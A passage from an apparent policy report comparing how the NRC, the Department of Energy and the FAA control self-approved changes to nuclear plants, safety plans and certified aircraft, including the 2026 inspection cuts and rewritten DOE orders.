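According to Utility Dive, a former NRC deputy administrator told the Inspector General that an amendment review might have caught the fault. A review would have brought in NRC specialists, who might have asked why the designers were confident that a larger bundle of tubes wouldn't vibrate. Members of the public could also have asked for a hearing, as people did over Millstone's amendment in 1995.

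But the reviewers would have started with Mitsubishi's calculations, which were wrong. To find the fault, they would have had to challenge Mitsubishi's model or run a better one. The NRC's 1988 review at Millstone shows how easily a regulator can accept an applicant's description when the calculations based on it look fine. An amendment review would probably have improved the chances of finding the fault, but nobody can say by how much.

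The same problem affects the operator's evaluation. Faster steam and more vibration would have made a tube failure more likely, which the criteria on accidents and malfunctions should catch. But Edison relied on a model that did not predict the vibration. An operator can address every question in 10 CFR 50.59 and still reach a false conclusion if the calculation behind it is bad.

### Oversight after the fact

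When an operator approves its own change, the NRC's main protection is the ability to check the operator's reasoning later. The operator must submit a summary report at least every 24 months. Unit 3's tube leaked after about a year of full-power operation, so an operator could meet that deadline and still not report a similar change until after the equipment had failed. The NRC no longer reviews these summaries, so it relies on inspectors who read a sample of the files.

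At San Onofre, inspectors reviewed the relevant evaluation but missed its shortcomings, so choosing the right evaluation to inspect isn't enough. Under NRC guidance, inspectors should understand why the agency approved the plant's licence before they judge an operator's evaluation, which can take a lot of time for a single evaluation.

Enforcement gives operators a reason to do the work properly even when an inspector is unlikely to see it. Under the 1996 policy, an operator could commit a serious violation by skipping a required evaluation, even if a later evaluation showed that the change had not needed approval. This makes sense because the operator made the change without knowing whether it needed approval. If the NRC excused every change that turned out well, operators would have less reason to check first.

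The NRC would also normally take no enforcement action over most safety-report violations that an operator discovered through a voluntary effort, as long as the operator fixed them and looked for others with similar causes. This didn't normally apply if the operator had already known about the problem and done nothing. A regulator that reads so few files needs companies to report their own errors, and the threat of a fine can discourage them from looking for those errors.

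### The 2026 inspection cuts

The NRC has since reduced the time its inspectors spend on these checks. In March 2026 its commissioners approved changes that, together with other recent and proposed cuts, reduce routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency cited better industry performance, improved technology, and directions from Congress and the president.

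Engineering inspections matter most here because they include evaluations under 10 CFR 50.59. The commissioners decided to hold a 175-hour team inspection every three years rather than annually, which averages about 58 hours a year, according to NRC slides. The new procedure, the NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026), took effect on 1 July and allows 175 to 210 hours per site for each inspection.

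Inspectors can ask for a list of all the operator's screenings and evaluations from the past four years, but they have time to review very few. By the procedure's estimate, each review takes five hours, so they could get through only 35 to 42 even if they did nothing else. At the rates NRC staff estimated in 2015, a site with one reactor would produce about 1,425 screenings and 15 evaluations in three years.

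Inspectors also have to examine other engineering work. Of the procedure's five sample inspection plans, three set aside five hours for a screening or evaluation, and two set aside none. These plans are only examples. Inspectors may see some evaluations while checking a modification, and they can choose to spend more time on self-approved changes. Still, an operator could reasonably expect that nobody from the NRC will read most of its files.

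The NRC also changed how it documents findings of very low safety significance. Operators must still correct any violations that inspectors find.

The case for the cuts is that the industry has a good record and inspectors should concentrate on the largest risks. Most of the discrepancies inspectors found after Millstone were not individually significant, so more inspections of the same kind might produce many minor findings and few important ones.

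But as Travers explained, the NRC started regular design inspections in 2000 because its performance indicators showed little about design problems. A plant can run well for years with an error in a safety calculation, because the error may not matter until something else goes wrong. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that operators are evaluating their changes properly. To judge that, the NRC would need to know how often inspectors find mistakes in the files they read, and how serious those mistakes are.

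The cuts also make the proposed changes to 10 CFR 50.59 riskier, because the agency's expert advisers recommended early audits or inspections and the new schedule doesn't specifically set aside time for them.

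## Rules against reducing commitments in nuclear quality, emergency and security plans

Nuclear operators also make promises about how people will work. A quality assurance programme describes how the operator checks its designs, parts and repairs. An emergency plan covers what staff will do if radioactive material escapes, and security plans cover the guards, their training and the plant's defences against physical and cyber attacks. The NRC accepts these documents before a plant operates, and operators later want to rewrite them. Because they are policies rather than equipment, the rules for changing them are the closest nuclear equivalent of rules for revising an AI safety framework.

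Quality, emergency and security plans each have their own rule for changes, which applies instead of the more general 10 CFR 50.59. The NRC's newer regulations for commercial plants include versions of all three rules in one section, 10 CFR 53.1565, *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information* (eCFR).

### Three tests

| | Quality assurance programme | Emergency plan | Security plans |
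|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for existing reactors | 10 CFR 50.54(a) | 10 CFR 50.54(q) | 10 CFR 50.54(p) |
| The operator needs prior approval if a change would | reduce the commitments the NRC accepted | reduce the plan's effectiveness | decrease the plan's safeguards effectiveness |
| How the operator gets approval | Submits the change; 60 days of silence counts as acceptance | Licence amendment | Licence amendment |
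| When the operator reports a self-approved change | With its regular safety report update, or within 90 days if the plant isn't yet operating | Within 30 days after the change takes effect, with a summary of its analysis | Within two months after the change |

None of the three tests mentions a minimal reduction, whereas four of the eight criteria in 10 CFR 50.59 allow a minimal increase. For emergency plans, the NRC's draft *Guidance on Making Changes to Emergency Plans for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2015) ruled out the idea of a "minor" reduction in effectiveness.

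### Quality programmes and the 60-day rule

Read strictly, a ban on reducing commitments could force an operator to seek approval before deleting a sentence that appears twice. The rule therefore exempts corrections to spelling and punctuation, administrative improvements and clarifications. It also lists six kinds of change that do not count as reductions:

- adopting a newer quality standard that the NRC has approved
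- using an alternative or exception that the NRC has approved in a safety evaluation, if the reasons for that approval apply to the operator's plant
- replacing specific job titles with generic ones that make each person's function clear
- replacing detailed organisation charts with generic ones, or with a written description
- deleting material that duplicates guides or standards the operator has already committed to follow
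- reorganising staff, as long as the people who do quality work keep enough authority and independence, including from pressure over cost and schedule

The exemption for newer standards is generous, since adopting one doesn't count as a reduction even if it requires less on some point. The NRC presumably considered that when it approved the standard.

The exemption for reorganisations takes the most judgement to apply. Suppose the head of quality used to report to the chief executive and now reports to the manager who has to finish repairs on time. That manager can now pressure the person who decides whether a repair is good enough. The operator would need approval for this change, even if the programme listed the same inspections and every task still had someone assigned to it.

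When a change reduces a commitment, the operator sends the NRC every affected page and a letter. The letter must identify the change, give the reason for it, and explain why the revised programme still meets the NRC's quality criteria and the commitments the NRC accepted earlier. Since the change reduces one of those earlier commitments, the last requirement probably refers to the ones that remain. The operator must keep a copy of the letter for three years.

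The NRC can accept the change by letter. If it sends no letter, the change counts as accepted 60 days after the operator submitted it.

This gives the operator a firm date and prevents a busy agency from blocking a change by ignoring it. But it also makes acceptance weak evidence that anyone reviewed the change. An inspector who finds no reply in the file years later can't tell whether the reviewer agreed with the operator's reasoning or never read it.

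Emergency and security plans have no such deadline, because reducing their effectiveness requires a licence amendment. The NRC (2009) explained why in a draft notice on emergency plans. Courts had held that when the NRC expands what a licence allows, it is amending the licence and must follow the amendment procedure. An operator with a less effective emergency plan would be running its reactor on terms the NRC had never authorised. The argument seems to apply at least partly to quality programmes too, but the rule for those programmes treats the NRC's silence as approval.

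### Promising less and achieving less

The test for quality plans is whether a change reduces what the operator promises, while the test for emergency and security plans is whether it reduces what the plans can achieve. An operator can promise less without making its plans less effective, or the reverse.

Suppose an emergency plan commits the operator to having two radiation technicians on every shift. After an accident, they would spend 20 minutes driving around the site taking readings. The operator installs automatic monitors that send the same readings to the control room within a minute, and now wants only one technician per shift.

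Under the revised plan, the operator commits to fewer people, so a test like the one for quality programmes would probably require it to get approval, however good the monitors were. Under the emergency test, the operator has to determine whether it can still do everything the two technicians did. The readings now arrive sooner, so that part of the plan has improved.

But suppose the second technician also had to check radiation levels before firefighters entered a damaged building. The monitors can't do that, and the remaining technician may be busy elsewhere. The operator is then less able to protect the firefighters, so the change reduces the plan's effectiveness even though the readings are faster. The operator could make up for this by training someone else on the shift to do the checks, since the 2009 notice let operators count measures that offset the effect of a change.

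The NRC's 2015 draft was not entirely clear about staffing cuts. It said that reducing the number of people available to respond would require prior approval, but it also described an operator that properly removed two positions without approval after a staffing analysis showed that the remaining staff could still perform every emergency function. The safest reading is that an operator can cut a position without approval only if it can show that the position is not needed in an emergency, or that someone or something else will do the work.

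An operator can also fall short of its commitments without changing them. In his slides *Changes to 10 CFR 50.54(q) for Emergency Plans*, NRC project manager Alexander Adams describes a plan that relies on a volunteer fire department, which then disbands. The operator hasn't changed the plan's wording, so the test for changes doesn't apply. But a separate part of the rule requires the operator to maintain the plan's effectiveness, so it still has to find other firefighters. Without that requirement, an operator could let its plan become less effective for years without triggering a review.

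A test of effectiveness is closer to what the public cares about and allows useful swaps like the monitors, but it is harder to check. An inspector can compare two versions of a programme in an afternoon and see which commitments were removed. To judge effectiveness, the inspector has to assess the operator's analysis, and NRC inspectors missed the shortcomings in such an analysis at San Onofre.

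Testing whether a change reduces a commitment also has a weakness, because the test only protects commitments that are specific enough to break. If Millstone's operator had deleted the vague word "abnormal" from its safety report, the NRC would have struggled to tell whether that reduced a commitment.

### What counts as a reduction in effectiveness

For years the emergency rule forbade operators to decrease a plan's effectiveness without approval but didn't define what counted as a decrease. By 2009, NRC staff had concluded from industry feedback and their own reviews of plan changes that operators needed a clearer and more consistent method. The draft notice defined a decrease as a change that reduces the operator's capability to perform an emergency planning function, meaning something the regulations require it to be able to do in an emergency. One NRC staff member formally objected to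 the draft. In 2011, the agency put essentially the same definition into the rule.

The notice gave examples of reductions. An operator might leave a major task unassigned, change its call-out system so that extra staff could no longer arrive within the time promised in the plan, or hand maintenance of its public warning system to a contractor without supervising the work properly.

A change that makes a plan more cautious can still count as a reduction. Emergency plans contain action levels, which are the readings or events that lead an operator to declare an emergency of a given severity. The notice counted a change as a reduction if it could make the operator declare an emergency that was too mild or too severe. The NRC's 2015 draft illustrated the danger of too much caution with a plan that would automatically evacuate everyone within five miles. People upwind of the plant would face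 the risks of evacuation without avoiding any radiation.

Operators also have to evaluate changes to how they measure a response time. If a plan requires an emergency centre to be working within an hour, the operator can't count it as working until its staff are ready to take over from the control room.

#### Why meeting the regulations isn't enough

A revised emergency plan must still meet the regulations and be no less effective than the plan the NRC approved. The operator needs an exemption if the revised plan doesn't meet the regulations, or a licence amendment if it meets them but is less effective.

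The second test exists because the regulations are broad. As Adams explained, some operators had to deal with problems specific to their sites. Suppose a plant is so remote that backup staff take a long time to arrive, and its operator therefore promised more people on each shift than NRC guidance called for. If the operator cuts the extra people, it may still meet the regulations, but its plan is worse because backup staff still take a long time to arrive.

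Another operator might have promised the same number of people out of caution, and may be able to cut those positions without reducing effectiveness. The two plans could contain identical sentences, so an operator has to know why it made a promise before it can judge whether dropping it would reduce effectiveness. The draft guide suggested looking for the reason in old letters to the NRC, inspection reports and testimony from licensing hearings.

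The guide also told operators not to argue that an accident had become less likely. Emergency plans exist in case the plant's other protections fail, so the probability of an accident doesn't affect how well a plan would work. The NRC's July 2026 proposal for changes to the plant itself takes the opposite approach to accident probability.

#### Shrinking the baseline

The NRC revised its guide because operators had misused the rule at three sites that closed permanently in 2013. Some operators assumed that shutting a plant and updating its safety report also changed the basis of its emergency plan, so they reduced the plan on their own authority.

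A closed plant needs less emergency planning because some accidents can no longer happen. But it still has spent fuel on site, and the fuel pool could catch fire. Under the draft guide, an operator must compare its revised plan with the plan the NRC approved. The operator may not first remove commitments it considers no longer necessary from the approved plan and then find that the revised plan is just as good as what remains. The NRC issued the final revision of the guide in July 2016.

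The NRC is supposed to decide whether a commitment is obsolete, so an operator that assumes it is obsolete has approved its own reduction. This mistake is tempting because each step can look reasonable, and the operator may even be right that the commitment is obsolete.

### Proposals to drop or narrow the emergency test

*Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)*, a 2018 draft rule on the NRC's website with no named author, would have removed the effectiveness test. An operator could have made almost any change without prior approval as long as the plan still met the regulations. According to a note in the draft, the operator "owns and manages" any margin above compliance.

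The operator would have reported each change within 30 days after making it, and the change would have counted as accepted if the NRC didn't object within 180 days. The draft borrowed acceptance by default from the rule for quality programmes, but that rule requires operators to submit reductions in commitments before making them. Under the draft, a bad emergency plan could have been in force for about half a year before the NRC rejected it. In return, operators would have kept records of every change until the licence ended, compared with three years for self-approved changes under the current rule.

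The NRC has kept the effectiveness test, though there is a reasonable argument for the draft. If the regulations describe an adequate emergency plan, it seems unfair to hold one operator to a higher standard than another only because it once promised more, and doing so may discourage operators from promising anything extra. But this argument fails for a plant like the remote one, whose operator promised more because the site needed it.

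The July 2026 reactor proposal would narrow the test to changes involving "risk-significant planning standards". These cover classifying an emergency, notifying people, assessing the release and protecting the public, along with adequate staffing and facilities. For other changes, the operator would only have to check that the plan still met the regulations. For example, an operator that had committed to more drills than the regulations require could apparently drop the extra ones without asking the NRC.

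This proposal is more careful than the 2018 draft because it keeps the test for the parts of a plan that matter most in the first hours of an accident. The technician in the earlier example would still be covered. The risk is that these parts depend on the others. For example, staff who rarely practise may be slow to classify an emergency, even if the plan's section on classification hasn't changed.

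The proposal would also end a requirement that people outside the emergency programme regularly review all of it. The NRC considers these reviews redundant because its own oversight programme covers the same areas. But the agency is also cutting its routine inspection hours, which makes this reasoning less convincing.

For quality assurance, the proposal would create a simpler set of criteria that companies could choose when building another copy of a proven reactor design. Approval would be stricter in one respect, because the NRC says it would have to approve changes to the new type of quality system before they take effect, and its description makes no exception for changes that keep every commitment.

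Oversight of security plans is also shrinking. On 3 April 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved a security inspection programme that uses about half the previous resources, according to the agency's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*. The American Nuclear Society reported in *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* that staff wanted to retire eight inspection procedures, including the one for security plan changes, and move their most risk-significant elements into two broader ones. Inspectors might still look at plan changes, but would no longer have a separate procedure for doing so.

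### Commitments that are not legally binding

Operators also make promises outside these approved programmes. For example, if the NRC asks about a valve that has failed at other plants, an operator might reply that it will inspect its own valves at every refuelling. The industry calls such a promise a regulatory commitment. Unlike a licence condition, it isn't legally binding in itself.

Operators manage these promises under NEI 99-04, a 1999 guideline that the NRC endorsed the following year. An operator that wants to change a commitment first checks whether a binding rule, such as 10 CFR 50.59 or one of the three tests above, governs the change. If none does, the operator considers whether the change could harm safety, whether the commitment is needed to comply with a regulation, and whether the NRC relied on the commitment in a decision.

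The answers determine whether and when the operator reports a change to the NRC. If the NRC relied on a commitment that the operator hasn't yet carried out, the operator should report the change before the date it had promised to meet. If the operator has already done what it committed to and now wants to stop or do something different, it can usually report the change later in a periodic summary. It can change less important commitments without telling the NRC, but it should keep a record of its reasons.

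NRC staff have audited samples of these commitments at each plant about every three years and generally concluded that operators were managing them adequately. When a commitment is essential to an NRC decision, the agency can make it a licence condition, and the operator then needs a licence amendment to change it.

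## Unreviewed safety questions at US Department of Energy nuclear facilities

The US Department of Energy both owns nuclear sites and regulates them, unlike the NRC, which licenses the companies in the previous sections but doesn't own their reactors. According to the department's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020), a revision of its safety rules, the department owns or leases places where people research, produce, dismantle and transport nuclear materials. Contractors run many of them. The department approves the safety basis itself, so a contractor that wants to make a significant change has to ask the department, which is also its customer.

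The main rule, 10 CFR 830.203 (reproduced in FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process*), calls a change that needs approval an "unreviewed safety question" (USQ), a term the NRC dropped in 1999. The rule also requires a contractor that discovers its safety analysis may be wrong to make the facility safe, tell the department and evaluate the problem, even if nobody has proposed a change.

### How contractors sort changes

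The rule covers facilities in hazard categories 1 to 3, which depend on how much radioactive material a facility holds and how much harm it could do. Each has a documented safety analysis, the counterpart of a reactor's FSAR, which sets out the facility's conditions, limits and hazard controls.

The contractor also writes a procedure for deciding which changes need approval, and the department has to approve that procedure. Later revisions need approval too, unless they only affect wording or format. The Department of Energy's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022), which is advice rather than law, gives the example of an office with a new title. The new title alone is an editorial change, but if it reflects a real change in who reports to whom, the procedure goes back to the department for approval. Without this requirement, a contractor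 could avoid asking for permission by rewriting the rules for when it must ask.

The guide interprets "change" broadly. Rerouting a drinking-water pipe above the electrical controls for safety equipment counts because a leak could disable the equipment, even if the safety analysis never mentions the pipe. Bringing in a crane for a short job can also count if the crane could fall and do more damage than the analysis considered. Ordinary maintenance usually doesn't count, but it can become a change. If a crew servicing a heat exchanger decides to plug some of its tubes, and the analysis didn't allow for the lost capacity, the plugging needs its own review.

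Contractors can skip that review for a categorical exclusion, a type of change that the department has agreed in advance couldn't foreseeably raise a USQ. Changes confined to office areas are a typical example. A list of recommended exclusions from EFCOG, a group of the department's contractors, has categories for maintenance, modifications, and editorial changes to procedures. Exclusions save repeated work, but a poorly defined one is worse than a single careless screening because every later change of that type skips the review.

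The contractor screens other changes against the safety analysis. If a change affects something the analysis describes, or introduces a test it doesn't describe, the contractor has to answer six questions. Four are about whether the change could increase the probability or consequences of events the analysis already covers, either accidents or malfunctions of equipment important to safety. The other two are about whether the change could create an accident or malfunction of a type the analysis doesn't cover. If any answer is yes, the contractor needs the department's approval.

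A second person checks the work, but the guide doesn't require that person to be from a separate part of the organisation. Each year the contractor sends the department a summary of the changes it put through the six questions. The summary can leave out everything the contractor excluded or screened out, so the department won't see a mistake at those stages unless it looks at the files. The guide recommends keeping all these records, including those for excluded and screened-out items, until the facility no longer holds enough radioactive material to fall under the rule. That is usually much longer than reactor operators must keep records of procedure changes.

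The guide mentions one assessment in which a department field office traced contractors' problems with the USQ process partly to the lack of a common procedure and common training. Without these, staff in two buildings might classify the same change differently. The guide suggests using the same procedure, forms and training programme across a site.

### Older wording, with a softer interpretation

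The department's questions keep much of the language that the NRC replaced in 1999:

| | NRC rule for reactors | Department of Energy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Known accidents and malfunctions | Approval for more than a minimal increase in likelihood or consequences | Approval if likelihood or consequences "could be increased" |
| New malfunctions | Approval if the result is different | Approval if the type is different |
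| Limits on barriers that hold in radioactive material | Separate criterion | No separate criterion |
| Methods of evaluation | Separate criterion | No separate criterion |

Like the NRC's old wording, "could be increased" would cover almost any new part if read literally. The guide avoids this by requiring approval only for a "discernible" increase, an approach it calls analogous to the NRC's.

The two standards can still give different answers. Suppose the safety analysis puts the dose from an accident at 10 rem, and a change would raise it to 11. A reactor operator with a limit of 25 rem could approve the change itself. A department contractor probably couldn't, because the guide compares the new dose with the figure in the analysis, which represents the risk the department accepted.

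But most of the department's safety analyses describe risks in broad categories, such as "unlikely" or "extremely unlikely". Suppose "unlikely" covers anything from once in 100 years to once in 10,000. A change that takes an accident from once in 5,000 years to once in 500 makes it ten times more likely without moving it into another category. Under the guide, an increase within a category can still count if it is obvious, for example if a safety device will have to work in harsher conditions than it was qualified for. But the guide doesn't call for detailed probability calculations for a routine replacement, so a contractor might never notice the tenfold increase.

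So it isn't clear that the older wording requires approval for more changes overall, though it probably does for digital equipment. According to the guide, replacing a mechanical control system with a digital one might create a malfunction of a different type, because the new system could fail in a different way. A reactor operator could approve the same replacement if the new failure had no new result and the change met the other criteria.

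Contractors also need approval for a change that is acceptable only with a new safety control. Suppose a contractor wants to store a flammable solvent and install a sprinkler system to deal with the added risk. Even if the building would be just as safe, the department wants to check that the sprinklers are good enough and that the contractor has added them to the safety basis.

Until 2020 the definition of a USQ also included a possible reduction in a "margin of safety" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). The department removed this test because it was vague and, in its experience, never caught a change that the other tests missed. Some commenters noted that the NRC had added new criteria when it dropped its own margin test. The department replied that the NRC's process for facilities other than reactors didn't include those criteria. This reply is fair for a waste store but less convincing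 for a reactor, where a contractor could make a change look safer by switching to a less cautious calculation. The six questions might catch this, since the guide includes a check on whether a change alters the assumptions behind a dose estimate, but none of them addresses it directly.

### When a discovery triggers the process

The USQ process also starts when a contractor finds a "potential inadequacy" in its safety analysis. It might find equipment that doesn't match the analysis, have an accident that the analysis didn't anticipate, or learn of an error in a calculation. The contractor needs only a credible reason to think the analysis may be wrong.

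In the guide's example, an analysis lists three pumps but the facility has two. Suppose these pumps cool tanks of radioactive liquid, and an engineer notices on Monday that one is missing. On Tuesday the contractor confirms that a crew removed it years ago, and declares a potential inadequacy. The contractor stops adding liquid to the tanks so that the remaining pumps have less heat to remove, and notifies the department. It doesn't need approval to restrict operations in this way, though the department can order stricter limits.

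The contractor then answers the six questions as if someone were now proposing to remove the third pump. If every answer is no, perhaps because the pump only cooled a tank that has been empty for years, the contractor could have approved the removal itself. In that case, it sends the department an evaluation of the facility's safety and can lift the restrictions without waiting for approval.

If the analysis relied on all three pumps, removing one made a cooling failure more likely, and the restrictions stay until the department approves a way forward. The contractor might install a new pump or show that two are enough. If a new pump takes eight months to arrive and the need to keep working is strong, the contractor can request temporary approval through a "justification for continued operation". This document specifies extra precautions, such as hourly temperature checks, and when the approval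 will end. Under the guide, contractors can't use a justification for planned work or to get around a refusal to change the safety basis.

| Step | Longest time the guide recommends |
|---|---|
| Investigate whether the analysis may be inadequate | 7 days |
| Make the facility safe once the contractor declares a potential inadequacy | Immediately |
| Answer the six questions | 7 days after the declaration |
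| Evaluate the facility's safety, if any answer was yes | 30 days, or no set limit if the facility is already in a mode where the problem poses no hazard |
| Operate under a justification for continued operation | 12 months |

The rule contains none of these deadlines, but under the guide, contractors' procedures should include time limits for the investigation and the six questions. The department has to approve the procedures and can grant extensions.

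Millstone's operator didn't report its early refuelling to the NRC until the year after it began looking into the issue. The NRC has separate rules for reporting such problems, but under the DOE guide's timetable a contractor would normally have a week to decide whether its analysis might be wrong. It would then have to restrict operations as necessary until it had evaluated the problem, which would give it a reason to finish quickly.

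They also give the contractor a reason not to declare a problem. The guide says that declaring a potential inadequacy shouldn't count against a contractor, while failing to evaluate one properly could. Like the NRC's leniency over errors that operators find and fix themselves, this encourages contractors to look for problems. But stopping work costs money, and the process doesn't have to begin while information is unconfirmed, so a contractor that would rather not stop could keep finding reasons to doubt the information. The guide tries to prevent this by saying contractors shouldn't delay a declaration to work out how serious the problem is.

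New scientific knowledge is harder to handle. Under the guide, if a ten-year review of natural hazards finds that the contractor needs to use newer earthquake data, that isn't yet a potential inadequacy. The contractor first prepares a new hazard analysis and compares the results with the facility's design. If every improved method triggered restrictions, contractors would have less reason to look for better ones. But a facility could operate normally for a long time while its contractor finished the new analysis, even if the old one underestimated the danger. The exception ends if the work shows that the existing analysis may be inadequate, so someone has to monitor the early results.

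An outside audit can also produce more concerns than the staff can investigate in a week. The guide lets the contractor and the department agree on a schedule that puts the most serious ones first, unless there is an imminent hazard. Under the guide, shutting down may be reasonable if there are several significant problems.

### When the owner is also the regulator

Owning the facilities gives the department some advantages. It can direct a contractor to change a safety basis, and the 2020 rule places no limits on that power. The department also pays for the work, so it can decide that an improvement is worth the money.

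But the department also wants its work done. When a contractor applies to continue operating after a discovery, the guide says the application should show a strong "safety or programmatic need". The department therefore judges both whether the work is safe enough to continue and how badly its own programme needs it. An official acting in good faith could give the schedule too much weight. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to give independent advice on the department's defence sites, but the board doesn't license them.

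The department also no longer has to approve contractors' yearly updates to their safety analyses. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required contractors to submit the updates for approval, but since 2020 they have only had to submit them. The department argued that yearly reviews repeated work because it had already approved the important changes through the USQ process. Commenters worried that the change increased reliance on the USQ process, and the department agreed that it did and said this was intentional.

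The argument works for changes the department has already seen. But the annual update also includes changes that contractors approved themselves, and reviewing the update gave the department a chance to notice a bad one. The department can still read the updates and order corrections, though busy officials may not do so if they don't have to sign anything.

### The orders rewritten for new reactors

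The conflict between the department's roles sharpened in 2025. President Trump called for at least three experimental reactors to start up by 4 July 2026, and the department created a pilot programme to oversee them. The department had previously regulated a small number of experimental reactors on government property. The programme extended its authority to more commercial designs, including several under construction outside its national laboratories.

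To speed up the work, officials rewrote the department's orders, the internal directives that supply much of the detail for applying its regulations. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) reported that the new versions loosened requirements for security, groundwater protection and record-keeping, and eliminated at least one key safety role. The department had shared them with the ten companies in the programme but did not publish them until after NPR's report. According to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026), the department cut 750 pages, about two-thirds of the original text.

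The department said it had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort" and had maintained safety and security standards. The copies NPR saw in January were marked "Approved" on their covers. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said the department was slashing the procedures that would normally ensure the reactors' safety. The group warned in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* that the changes might extend beyond the pilot programme.

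The cuts to record-keeping are more worrying than the drop in page count, because an inspector can't check a decision that nobody wrote down. Some of the deleted text may have been repetitive, and a page count doesn't show that a reactor is less safe.

The USQ rule itself seems to have survived, since the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Subpart B to Part 830* still contained the department's safety basis policy in August 2026. Regulations are harder to change quietly than orders, because the department normally has to publish a proposal and take comments. It did so in January 2026 with *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2026). According to AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, the proposal would remove several worker-protection requirements for some of the department's reactor contractors.

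In 2018 the department proposed that its regulation cite a particular standard "or successor document" for sorting facilities into hazard categories. Commenters objected that the department could then change the sorting method, and so potentially which facilities the USQ rule covered, without asking the public. The department dropped the phrase. But officials could still rewrite the department's orders without asking the public, while contractors needed approval for a substantive change to a single USQ procedure.

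### Reusing the department's approvals

A company that tests a reactor under the department's authority needs an NRC licence if it later wants to sell the design commercially. A new NRC rule makes it easier to reuse the earlier approval. The NRC published the rule on 26 October 2026 and it took effect on 25 November, according to *Up & Atom*, a blog by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

Under *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, an applicant can cite an authorisation from the Department of Energy or the Department of War to help show that its design's safety functions work. The applicant must explain how the authorisation satisfies the NRC's rules and address any differences in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions. For example, a company that tested its reactor in a desert and now wants to build one beside a river would have to address the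 risk of flooding.

Using an authorised reactor as the baseline for reviewing its commercial version is similar to change control. In its April 2026 proposal, the NRC said it expected not to repeat other departments' technical reviews, as long as they covered the same issues. That could save a lot of work, but it relies on the first review being sound. If the Department of Energy missed a flaw that is also in the commercial version, comparing the two versions wouldn't reveal it. The department may also have done that review under the shortened orders and against a political deadline.

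The final rule includes some protection against this. The existing regulation gives applicants two ways to demonstrate a new design's safety functions. The proposal would have added a third, which was a previous authorisation together with successful testing. The final version instead seems to treat the authorisation as evidence that applicants can use to meet the existing requirements. Newsroom America reported that the NRC, after receiving 136 comment submissions, also clarified that applicants remain responsible for meeting all its requirements.

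Guidance signed in December 2025 also lets NRC staff observe DOE and Pentagon reactor reviews, ask questions and submit input (Camacho, 2026, *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*). An NRC engineer who doubts a calculation could challenge it before the reactor is built, though the relevant department would still decide whether to authorise the test.

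## How the FAA classifies changes to a certified aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Manufacturers may then build and modify the design for decades. Each change is classified in two ways, by who has to approve it and by which year's safety standards it has to meet. People confuse the two classifications because their labels sound alike. A "major" change needs the FAA's approval, but it can still be "not significant", which means it may follow old standards.

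### Minor and major changes

*Changes to Type Certificates* (eCFR) classifies a change as minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness (the aircraft's fitness to fly safely). All other changes are major. Moving a coat hook in the cabin would presumably be minor, while adding a fuel tank would be major.

A manufacturer can get a minor change approved through a method the FAA accepts before sending the agency any data. For a major change, it must give the FAA the design data, show that the change and everything it affects meet the applicable standards, explain how it showed this, and certify compliance.

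Like "minimal" in the reactor rule, "appreciable" has no numerical threshold. An improvement can also be an appreciable effect, so making a wing much stronger is a major change.

### How delegation works

The FAA delegates some of the checking of major changes to private individuals and companies, as federal law allows. A large manufacturer can hold an Organization Designation Authorization, under which a unit of its own employees makes certain findings for the FAA. The agency approves the unit's procedures and supervises its work.

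Suppose a manufacturer wants to cut a cargo door into a fuselage. Its design engineers calculate that the surrounding structure will be strong enough and write a report. Another employee, from the authorised unit, checks the report against the FAA's strength standard. If the report shows that the design meets the standard, that employee makes a finding of compliance, which counts as the FAA's own. The FAA can keep other findings for itself, such as those about unfamiliar technology.

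The authorised employee approves the change on the FAA's behalf, unlike a reactor operator that approves its own change. A change may therefore have FAA approval even though no FAA employee has read the report.

The manufacturer's engineers often know the aircraft best, and delegating findings to them frees the FAA's specialists for harder problems. But the people making the findings work for a company that wants its certificate soon. FAA rules require the company to protect them from interference and conflicting duties, though it still pays their salaries. Congress tightened the delegation system after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

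### Why the FAA wrote the changed product rule

The FAA updates its standards as technology changes and as it learns about design flaws, but an older design usually doesn't have to meet the new standards. Until the early 1940s, a manufacturer that wanted to fit a different engine had to apply for a new type certificate and meet current standards. This was not much of a burden because standards changed slowly, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000). When standards began to change faster, the FAA's predecessor started requiring a new certificate only for quite extensive design changes.

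This made it attractive to keep modifying an old design. For most changes, manufacturers could choose between the standards in the existing certificate and the current ones, and the FAA couldn't insist on the current ones just to make aircraft safer. By 2000, some aircraft in production had evolved from models certified 25 years earlier. Small changes from one version to the next could add up to an aircraft very different from the original.

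The FAA didn't consider these aircraft unsafe. It thought they had features that addressed the intent of most current standards, but manufacturers didn't have to demonstrate this.

The FAA published the changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, in June 2000. Manufacturers had to follow it for airliners from December 2001 and for other aircraft, engines and propellers a year later. The rule also covers supplemental type certificates, which approve modifications, including those by companies that didn't design the aircraft. Otherwise, a manufacturer could have avoided newer standards by applying for a supplemental certificate instead of amending its original type certificate.

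The FAA didn't require every changed aircraft to meet every current standard. It argued that redesigning parts that a change doesn't affect could be unreasonably expensive and could make the aircraft less safe by introducing unforeseen problems.

### What makes a change significant

Under the rule, a change and the areas it affects must normally meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies. If the change isn't significant, the manufacturer can generally use older standards, though none older than those already in its certificate. A change is automatically significant if it fails any of three tests:

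- The aircraft keeps its general configuration. Adding slats to the front of the wings fails this test.
- It keeps its principles of construction. Replacing a metal primary structure with a composite one fails.
- The assumptions behind the original certification remain valid. Reducing the number of pilots fails, because the FAA certified the cockpit for a larger crew.

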